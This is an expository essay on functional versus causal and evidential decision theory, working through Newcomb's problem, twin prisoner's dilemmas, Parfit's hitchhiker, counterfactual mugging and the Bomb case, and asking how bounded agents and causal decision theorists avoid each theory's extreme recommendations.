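# Do bounded agents that approximate functional decision theory avoid its extreme recommendations?

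## The two theories and what makes an agent bounded

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when it is uncertain of their outcomes. Much of the philosophical argument has been between two views. On causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. On evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third view, functional decision theory (FDT). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. On FDT, an agent should choose the output of its decision function that would be best, counting every place where someone or something computes or accurately models that function.

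In some cases CDT and FDT each lead to extreme recommendations, meaning advice that most people, including many experts, find plainly wrong. In one case a follower of FDT should take a box that visibly contains a bomb. A follower of CDT should defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will end after a set number of rounds. Yet people who accept CDT mostly do not behave like that, and the question is whether people or machines that follow FDT imperfectly would also avoid its extreme recommendations. The answer depends largely on which part of FDT an imperfect follower would fail to carry out, so the two theories need to be stated fairly exactly.

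### Three formulas

All three theories are expected utility theories. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome if she acts in a certain way, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares write the total for an act a as

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

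Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of oⱼ, and x is everything the agent has observed so far. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would occur in the hypothetical scenario where she does a after observing x. The theories differ only in the meaning of the hooked arrow, which specifies what the agent should vary and what she should hold fixed when she imagines doing a.

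EDT has the simplest reading:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

A is the set of acts open to the agent, and "argmax" means the act that makes the expression after it largest. V is the utility of the outcome, E is the average weighted by the agent's probabilities P, and the vertical bar means "given that". OBS and ACT are variables for what she observes and what she does. She treats her own act as further evidence about the world and works out the expected utility given that evidence.

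For CDT she needs a graph G as well, with arrows running from causes to effects:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets ACT to a, recalculates whatever ACT causally affects, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the probability of any past event that merely correlates with the act.

FDT keeps Pearl's operator and applies it to something else:

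FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The graph G now has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for causes. The agent now imagines a different output from the procedure that produces her physical act, rather than a change to the act itself. The underlined expression on the right names a variable in her model of the world. This variable stands for whatever FDT would output given her beliefs, graph and observations, and she can reason about it before she knows its value.

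The second change is that FDT's formula no longer conditions on OBS = x. A CDT agent takes what she has seen as settled and works out the best act from there. An FDT agent uses what she has seen only to identify which variable to set, namely her output on the input x. If she imagines a different output, she may be imagining a world in which she would never have observed x. This makes FDT updateless, meaning that she chooses what looked best before the observation and keeps to it afterwards. FDT's advice about the bomb comes from this feature. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent selects a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each possible situation, though as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

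In most situations, an act correlates only with what it causes, and all three formulas give the same answer. Their answers differ when someone else's behaviour matches the agent's for a reason other than the agent's act causing it.

### Two calculators

A decision function is the mapping from an agent's situation, beliefs and goals to her choice, considered apart from the body or machine that carries it out. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it matters with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows the same, because both compute the same sum. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them. Subjunctive dependence is the relation between two systems whose behaviour matches because both compute the same function, whether or not one causes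 the other.

Two calculators can share a feature without having the kind of dependence FDT relies on. If one in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have changed nothing in Tokyo. EDT cannot distinguish this correlation from the one between their answers to the same sum, and CDT ignores both unless there is a causal link. Errors weaken the dependence between the answers without removing it. If a cosmic ray corrupted one display, the other would still be good evidence of what the corrupted one should show.

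A predictor is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. The predictor and the agent can be related in the same way as the two calculators. The predictor's model of her might be a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. To the extent that the model matches her reasoning, it reaches her answer for the same reasons she does.

The theory's weak spot is that it requires reasoning about what would happen if a function returned a different output. A function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. Supposing that it returns "defect" therefore means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph of dependencies as given, and they call discovering such dependencies from observation perhaps the largest open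 problem for FDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017) acknowledge a further gap in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together, but measuring how much would require a theory of similarity between algorithms, which does not yet exist.

These gaps in the foundations are also a practical problem for a real agent, who has no graph to consult and must judge for herself who is modelling her, and how well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people already notice when others are predicting them and take it into account, so workable rules of thumb must exist. That seems right when the predictor is a friend or a business partner, but it is much less clear what the rule would be for a stranger who has read a file about you.

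### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time, and dollars stand for utility.

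An agent who follows CDT reasons that her choice cannot change what is in box B. If f is her probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth f × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth f × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever f is, so she takes both. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so it usually leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000.

A follower of FDT lets the forecast vary with her choice, because the predictor's model of her computes the same function. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever way the agent chooses. Then

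- one box is worth p × $1,000,000;
- two boxes are worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

With p = 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box is better whenever 1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

The threshold is that low because the prizes are so unequal. An FDT follower takes only box B if doing so raises the chance that it is full by more than $1,000/$1,000,000, or one in a thousand. If box A held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. A good record is not enough by itself. Suppose a predictor writes "one box" for everybody without looking at them, in a town where 95% of people take one box. The predictor is right 95% of the time, but box B is full whatever the agent does, so an FDT follower should take both.

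An obvious objection is that a follower of FDT who knows her own mind will be 99% sure that box B is full, so she should also take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function giving that answer, and then the predictor's model gives it too. Imagining a different choice with the same forecast would be like imagining a sound calculator that shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. A causal decision theorist will say that she should hold the forecast fixed, since the money is already in the box or it isn't. Each side has a dominance argument, which aims to show that its option is better however things stand, but each argument depends on that side's way of imagining the alternatives.

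Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to judge a theory by how well its followers do. In his critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identifies this as the intuition behind their whole paper. Defenders of CDT have long replied that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational.

### The psychological twin

In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent faces her twin rather than a predictor. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

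| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The follower of CDT notes that nothing she does will affect her twin's choice. If the twin cooperates, she gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating, and if the twin defects, she gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting gets her $1,000 more either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

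The follower of FDT asks what her reasoning should conclude. The same reasoning is going on in both rooms, so it will reach the same conclusion in both. If both cooperate, she gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, she gets $1,000. So she cooperates, purely out of self-interest, and so does the twin.

The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. Let m be the chance that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whatever that choice is. Cooperating is worth m × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000. Cooperation wins when m is above 0.5005, the same figure as before. The twins therefore need not be perfect copies, and Soares and Levinstein describe the other player as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. But m counts only if the match comes from a shared way of deciding, and without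 a theory of similarity, someone has to judge that informally.

### Where the theory came from

Soares and Levinstein credit related ideas to the philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham. Spohn had defended an unusual version of CDT that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT descends more directly from two proposals made outside academic philosophy. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own source code. The algorithm should work out what would follow if it returned one output rather than another, in every program that runs it or something logically equivalent. This proposal became updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky reached similar verdicts with timeless decision theory, which adds the outputs of abstract computations to ordinary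 causal diagrams. FDT generalises Dai's theory and succeeds Yudkowsky's. *The Journal of Philosophy* later published a version of the Damascus paper by Levinstein and Soares (2020), also titled *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

### Bounded agents

A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory, computing power, self-knowledge or self-control. Every person and every machine is bounded. In a textbook chapter, *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. She is able to say the words "181 and 457", and their correctness follows from arithmetic she already accepts. An ideal maximiser of expected utility would say them, but hardly anyone could work out the answer in time. Memory is also a constraint, since a robot with opinions on 50 logically independent propositions might have to store a probability for each of about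 1.1 quadrillion combinations. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that full calculation often takes more time and effort than the result is worth, even where an agent could manage it, and that in some settings simple rules reliably do better than complicated ones.

FDT makes unusually heavy demands on the last two items in the definition. The agent needs some idea of which function she is computing before she can tell who else computes it. She must then go through with a choice that may look bad at the moment of acting. In a MIRI-published exchange with an anonymous commenter, Soares grants that some people may lack the willpower to follow the correct decision theory, just as some may lack the will to follow the correct moral theory. He also allows that following it in full could turn out to be humanly impossible, though he would not bet on that. He thinks he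 can follow FDT himself where its advice is counter-intuitive.

That concession separates two easily confused questions: what the ideal theory recommends in a case, and what an approximator will do in it. An approximator is a bounded agent who accepts a decision theory as her ideal but follows it only imperfectly or in some cases. An appeal to human limits can show that FDT's extreme advice seldom leads to extreme conduct, but not that FDT doesn't give that advice. If every approximator of FDT refused the box with the bomb, FDT would still imply that they should have taken it.

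Thorstad similarly distinguishes judging a way of deciding from judging the act that results. A traveller who books the first hotel room that meets her standards may be deciding sensibly and still miss a much better room. Likewise, "ignore far-fetched dependencies" might be a good rule for a human follower of FDT even if it sometimes leads her to acts that are wrong according to FDT.

An approximator also doesn't have to work through the formula. Schwarz points out that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose, not how the agent arrives at them. A fielder, for example, catches a ball by moving so that its angle stays within a certain range, without calculating its path. Someone who keeps promises out of habit may do what FDT requires in many cases without having heard of subjunctive dependence. Soares explains his own readiness to take one box in much the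 same way, as an ordinary human ability to do what one has promised.

FDT's developers meant it for limited agents from early on. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) looked for an ideal procedure "suitable for approximation by artificial systems" and argued that neither standard theory could supply one. Yudkowsky and Soares work out their cases with tiny models because the formulas are intractable for anything realistic. They expect the three theories' relative strengths and weaknesses to be similar for bounded agents and ideal ones. They argue briefly that someone who approximates EDT will behave differently from someone who approximates CDT. That is no doubt true in some cases, but it does not follow that approximators differ in the same cases as ideal agents do, or by as much.

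FDT adds a complication because a predictor forecasts the agent's actual behavior, including her lapses. Suppose an approximator takes one box in four cases out of five and both in the fifth, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not she lapses. Her average takings are 0.8 × $990,000 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $794,200, which is well below the ideal follower's $990,000 but still about seventy times what a consistent two-boxer makes. Her loss is roughly proportional to how often she lapses. Approximation may do more harm in the twin's dilemma, because two people who approximate FDT in different ways might not be computing the same function.

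## The cases in which the two theories give their most extreme advice

In the twin's dilemma, a follower of CDT defects and gets $1,000, when cooperating would have got her $1,000,000. Few people have a psychological twin, but people often play such games more than once. A follower of CDT then seems to have a good causal reason to cooperate, because defecting today may lead the other player to defect tomorrow. But if both players know when the game will end, backward induction, which works from the last round to the first, removes that reason.

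### Backward induction

Suppose two followers of CDT play exactly ten rounds, each for the same stakes as the twins' single round. After each round, both see what happened.

1. In round ten, there is no later round for a move to influence. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so both defect.
2. In round nine, each knows that both will defect in round ten whatever happens now. Cooperating can't earn any goodwill, and defecting can't provoke a punishment that wasn't coming anyway. Only the payoffs of round nine matter, so both defect.
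3. In round eight, each can work out the two steps above. She knows that both will defect in the last two rounds, so again only the current payoffs matter and both defect.
4. The same reasoning applies to round seven and to every round before it, back to the first.

Each player finishes with $10,000, but would have had $10 million if both had cooperated throughout. A longer game doesn't help, since over a thousand rounds each would make $1 million instead of $1 billion.

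The argument depends on what the players know about each other, as well as on their following CDT. Against someone who simply copies her previous move, a follower of CDT does far better by cooperating until the last round, because her cooperation then causes the other player's. The argument that she defects in round ten requires only that she follow CDT. For round nine, she must also know that the other player follows it. For round eight, she must also know that the other player knows she follows it, and each earlier round adds another layer, making nine by round one. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that both players follow CDT, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players must also keep these beliefs even if one of them cooperates, which the argument rules out.

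A follower of FDT who plays ten rounds against her twin cooperates in all of them. Their moves always match, so she compares only plans that both would carry out, and the best of these earns each of them $10,000,000. Against a stranger whose reasoning is unrelated to hers, FDT gives the same advice as CDT, because their moves are not linked in this way.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent who follows CDT can also die because she can't make a believable promise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift into the city. The driver will take her only if she agrees to visit a cash machine on arrival and hand over $1,000. The driver can't enforce this agreement afterwards but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing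 $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, a follower of CDT has nothing to gain by paying. If she foresees this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always notices the lie and leaves her in the desert. EDT also advises her not to pay, because once she is safe, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Many people find this advice perverse. While still in the desert, a follower of CDT would welcome any device that forced her to pay later.

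A follower of FDT chooses the output of her decision function for the situation in which she has arrived in the city. The driver's verdict on her promise depends on that same output. If the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well, then

- the policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average;
- the policy of refusing costs 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

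So she pays, although she is already safe and the driver can do nothing to her. As in Newcomb's problem, the driver only has to be right slightly more than half the time for paying to be the better policy. Many people would say she ought to pay, so FDT's advice isn't extreme here. The same calculation gives advice that is harder to accept in a different case.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

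Yudkowsky and Soares take the next case from Gary Drescher, who made both of Newcomb's boxes transparent. The predictor has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A and its $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both are full.

A follower of CDT takes both boxes, since that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. EDT also recommends taking both here because, given that box B is full, taking both indicates a larger payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the most common view.

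A follower of FDT who sees two full boxes leaves the $1,000. She compares two policies for this situation, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The comparison assumes that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty box B, because that is the best choice then and gets her $1,000.

- If her policy is to take one box when both are full, she gets 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average.
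- If her policy is to take both when both are full, she gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

Oddly, when she considers taking both boxes, she has to imagine a world in which box B is probably empty and she never sees the million dollars she is looking at.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this case is exactly equivalent to the hitchhiker's, because in each someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. They suspect that people judge the two cases differently because one story draws attention to the money in the box and the other to a death in the desert, or because refusing to pay the driver looks like betraying a rescuer. They also point out that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to taking one box if someone warned them in advance. A follower of EDT would even pay for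 a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full.

These arguments show convincingly that it is good to be someone who takes one box, but they don't establish that it is right to leave the $1,000 once the million is in plain view. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that among people who already see a full box, those who follow CDT end up with more money.

FDT's advice when box B is empty depends on the predictor's exact rule. In Schwarz's version, the predictor fills the box for people it expects to take one box, without specifying what they would see. Someone who takes one box when B is full and both when it is empty would therefore make either prediction correct. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, a follower of FDT who finds B empty takes both boxes and loses nothing by doing so. If the predictor instead rewarded only people who would take one box whatever they saw,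 FDT would tell its followers to take B alone even when they could see it was empty, and they would leave with nothing.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker's case and in the transparent boxes, the agent already has her million when she has to give something up. *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov (2009), describes a case in which the agent has received nothing when she is asked to pay. Omega, the forum's usual name for a superhuman predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is honest and can predict what you would have done. Your answer will have no other consequences.

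Before the toss, the calculation is simple.

- The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- The policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Omega doesn't have to predict perfectly. If it predicts correctly with probability p whichever policy you have, paying is better whenever 5,000 × (2p − 1) > 50, which means p > 0.505.

After the toss, you know you have lost the bet. According to *Counterfactual mugging*, an entry in LessWrong's old wiki, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100, and updateless decision theory recommends paying. FDT's formula is updateless too, so if you follow it, you pay even though you have received nothing in return and know you never will.

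Opinions on this case are less settled than on the others. An entry on LessWrong reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers. That version is easier than the one where Omega comes only once, because paying today might raise the chance of a prize next time, and then CDT would also recommend paying.

### Bomb

The most extreme advice comes from a case that William MacAskill devised in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

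A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would choose. If it predicted Right, it put a bomb in Left. If it predicted Left, it put nothing there. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted you would take Right and put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life. You are the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict you again, so you cannot later be rewarded for being someone who takes Left.

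A follower of CDT or EDT sees the bomb, pays $100 and walks away. A follower of FDT compares policies for what to do when she sees the bomb and the note. Let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for her as losing her life.

- If her policy is to take Left, the simulation almost certainly took Left too, so there is no bomb and she pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases the predictor errs and she dies. The expected cost is D/10²⁴.
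- If her policy is to take Right, the expected cost is $100, less a minute fraction of a cent for the chance that the predictor errs and she finds Left empty.

Taking Left is the better policy whenever D/10²⁴ < 100, or D is below $10²⁶, which is about a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If she puts D at $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs her a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar on average. FDT therefore recommends Left. Someone who follows this advice and sees the bomb still takes Left, knowing that it will kill her. MacAskill finds this recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT, though defenders of FDT deny that it refutes the theory.

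The predictor's rule is easy to state backwards. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a defence of a modified FDT, states at first that the predictor puts the bomb in Left if it predicted Left. Under that rule, taking Left would almost certainly kill the agent, and every theory would recommend paying the $100. But the prediction later given in the post's version of the note is Right, as in MacAskill's text, and the rest of the post's argument follows his rule.

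FDT's advice also depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill's text doesn't specify. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that the simulation might have faced a Left box with no bomb in it, in which case it would have taken Left. An agent who then sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and since the predictor never modelled her response to a bomb, she can take Right without affecting the prediction. An updateless theory then recommends Right too. The extreme advice follows only if the predictor modelled her with the bomb and the note in front of her. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a predictor that would do this. It works out how she would respond to the note, then leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left.

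### What FDT's extreme cases have in common

All these cases involve a predictor who is accurate enough for the stakes. In Bomb, a follower of FDT takes Left only if the error rate multiplied by D is less than the fee. If she puts D at $10 million and the fee is $100, she takes Left only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. If the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, which would be astonishing for human behaviour, the policy of taking Left costs $1,000 on average, so FDT recommends Right.

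FDT can recommend a sacrifice even when the predictor is less accurate, if the sacrifice is small compared with the benefit. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if it expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. If waking up is worth W to you and losing the leg costs L, a policy of cutting it off is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and a policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × W. FDT recommends cutting it off unless the loss is nearly as bad as never waking up. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the leg in place of the payment, and the predictor is only ten times less likely to err than the driver.

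The agent must also be certain of the set-up. In Bomb, she has to believe that the predictor really simulated her, that its record is genuine and that it followed its own rule. Suppose that before looking into the box she gives probability c to one way the story could be false, namely that a bomb is in Left whatever she would choose. Taking Left then costs her about c × D, and taking Right still costs $100. With D at $10 million, FDT recommends Right once c exceeds 1 in 100,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be surer than that about a dead stranger's record. The philosophical case stipulates that she is, which is a fair way to test what a theory implies but a poor guide to the situations its followers would face.

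Accuracy and certainty wouldn't lead to extreme advice if the agent reconsidered once she saw how things had turned out. FDT requires her to keep to the policy that looked best beforehand, and in counterfactual mugging and Bomb she does so even after seeing that it has turned out badly. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes the rare disaster as the downside of a policy that does well in all the other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that following FDT can mean doing badly in the world the agent observes. Refusing to pay a blackmailer after receiving the threat can be another example.

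Comparing FDT with EDT helps to show which part of FDT is responsible for its extreme advice. EDT agrees with FDT about the twin and the original Newcomb's problem, but sides with CDT in Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging and Bomb. FDT differs from both theories in those four cases because it is updateless. An agent who reasoned about twins and predictors as FDT requires, but treated whatever she had seen as settled, would still cooperate with her twin and would take Right in Bomb. But she would also refuse to pay the driver, and so would probably die in the desert.

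The table gives the verdicts, assuming that the twins always match and that the mugger never errs. The last column compares the average result of FDT's policy with that of the alternative.

| Case, at the moment of choice | CDT | EDT | FDT | FDT's policy against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin, one round | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | $1,000,000 against $1,000 |
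| The same, ten rounds | Defect in every round | Cooperate in every round | Cooperate in every round | $10,000,000 against $10,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay $1,000 | −$10,990 against −$990,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both | Take both | Take only box B | $990,010 against $11,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Keep the $100 | Keep the $100 | Pay $100 | $4,950 against $0 |
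| Bomb, with the bomb visible in Left | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left if D is below $10²⁶ | −D/10²⁴ against −$100 |

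## How causal decision theorists escape their theory's extremes

Backward induction leads two followers of CDT to defect in all ten rounds only if both know when the game will end, each is certain how the other reasons, and nothing outside the game depends on their moves. People who accept CDT rarely play under those conditions. When they include what they know and care about in the description of the game, CDT itself often recommends cooperation.

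### Repetition and reputation

Most relationships have no known last round. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each round, another follows with probability w. Her partner cooperates until she defects, and then defects for good. If she always cooperates, she earns 3/(1 − w) on average, and if she always defects, she earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2. So if she is more likely than not to meet this partner again, CDT recommends cooperating, because her cooperation now causes him to cooperate later.

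A follower of CDT can also have reason to cooperate when her next partner will be someone else. A hitchhiker who has reached the city has nothing more to gain from her driver, but drivers talk to each other. If she follows CDT, she pays when refusing would make her lose future lifts worth more than $1,000. This depends on people remembering what others did and passing it on.

Players can cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed, if each is slightly unsure what the other knows about that number. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number is enough.

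### Doubt about the other player

A follower of CDT may know exactly when the game will end and still be unsure who she is playing against. The following example is simplified, because it gives the opponent a fixed rule instead of letting him reason. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and there are N rounds. With probability p, the opponent cooperates until she crosses him and defects from then on. Otherwise he defects in every round. She compares two plans, which earn these totals:

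| Her plan | Opponent cooperates until crossed | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, but defect in the last round or once he has defected | 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2 | 0 + (N − 1) = N − 1 |
| Defect in every round | 5 + (N − 1) = N + 4 | N |

Starting with cooperation earns her 2N − 2 more against the conditional cooperator but 1 less against the constant defector, because she cooperates for one round before learning that he defects. So cooperation is better when p(2N − 2) > 1 − p, or p > 1/(2N − 1). The threshold is 1/19, or about 5%, for ten rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred. In a single round, no value of p is high enough. If she puts p at 10% in a ten-round game, her expected payoff is 11.3 from cooperating until the last round and 10.4 from constant defection.

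*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models a game in which both players reason. Column thinks there is a small probability δ that Row can only play Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Row is very likely an ordinary maximiser, but if she defects after Column has cooperated, she reveals this, and both then defect for the rest of the game. So while many rounds remain, she has good reason to behave like a Tit-for-Tat player, and Column has good reason to cooperate with her.

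The result covers every sequential equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans in which each move is the best available at that point, given beliefs that fit what has happened so far. In all of them, the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. So in a long enough game, both players cooperate in nearly every round. Kreps and colleagues point out that the limit is generous. With the payoffs used above and δ at 5%, their proof guarantees only that Row will imitate Tit-for-Tat while more than 122 rounds remain, so it doesn't guarantee cooperation in a ten-round game, although cooperation may well occur.

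Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is a maximiser, provided Row isn't sure that he knows. She plays Tit-for-Tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he also profits. Kreps and colleagues show that further layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows have the same effect, so cooperation survives as long as it isn't common knowledge that Row is a maximiser. Real people hardly ever have such common knowledge.

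Other doubts have weaker effects. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, the two can cooperate until the last few rounds, but constant defection is also an equilibrium. If only one of them has this doubt, both defect throughout. Andreoni and Miller tested the Tit-for-Tat model in the laboratory and reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it appeared to predict play well.

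### Limited memory

All these players can carry out any plan, however complicated, but real players can't. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman writes that the number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He models a limited player as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Constant defection needs one state and Tit-for-Tat needs two.

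Counting rounds takes far more states. An automaton needs T different states to cooperate with a steady cooperator for T − 1 rounds and then defect in round T. If it returned to an earlier state before then, it would loop, and would either defect too soon or never defect. A player with fewer than T states therefore can't carry out the last-round defection with which backward induction begins.

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that strict maximisers with complete information can cooperate if they play through automata with a limited number of states. For any whole number k, if the game's number of rounds, T, is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. If 10,000 rounds were enough for k = 4,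 the range would run from 10 states to 10¹⁶. Many of these automata have enough states to count to 10,000, but the players also have to keep track of complicated patterns in each other's moves, which uses up the states they would need for counting.

This escape disappears when the players have enough memory. Neyman also states that if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, at a high enough rate, the equilibria are exactly those of unlimited players. Constant defection is an equilibrium whatever the limits, since each player needs only one state to carry it out. So the 1985 theorem explains how cooperation between limited players is possible, but gives no reason to expect it.

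### Indifference to small gains

The economist Roy Radner instead dropped the assumption that players always choose their best response. In his model, from *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, competing firms settle for responses close to the best one. If the industry lasts long enough, these firms can collude for most of its life.

The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players each cooperate until the other defects, they earn 30 each over ten rounds, and either could earn 32 by defecting in the last. Over a thousand rounds, a last-round defection would raise a player's total from 3,000 to 3,002, a gain of less than 0.1%. A player who ignores gains that small cooperates to the end. Conlon (1996) proves in *Cooperation for pennies* that, for a class of "smooth" games, ignoring very small gains can support full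 cooperation until very near the end.

But the gain is small only compared with the whole game. In the last round she can have 5 instead of 3, and a follower of CDT who reconsiders then will take the 5. She will settle for 3 only if she keeps judging her plan as she did at the start of the game, or if she is very easily satisfied. In either case she isn't maximising expected utility as CDT requires.

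*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) derives results about repetition, near-best responses and incomplete information from one central theorem. Folk theorems show that repeated play can sustain almost any outcome in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. These outcomes include cooperation but also many uncooperative ones, so a follower of CDT may still need a way to settle on a good one.

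### Binding commitments

Causal decision theorists can also change the payoffs in advance. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people gain by giving up options, for instance by signing contracts or staking their reputation on a threat. If the hitchhiker signs an enforceable contract with a $2,000 penalty for not paying, then at the cash machine she would lose $1,000 by paying and $2,000 by refusing, so she should pay according to CDT. The contract is worth up to $979,010 to her, the difference between the expected costs of refusing and of paying.

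Contracts require courts, and the other side has to know about them, both of which would be hard for someone dying in a desert to arrange. They also have to be made early enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that under CDT an agent will pay to bind herself to taking one box, but only before Newcomb's predictor has examined her.

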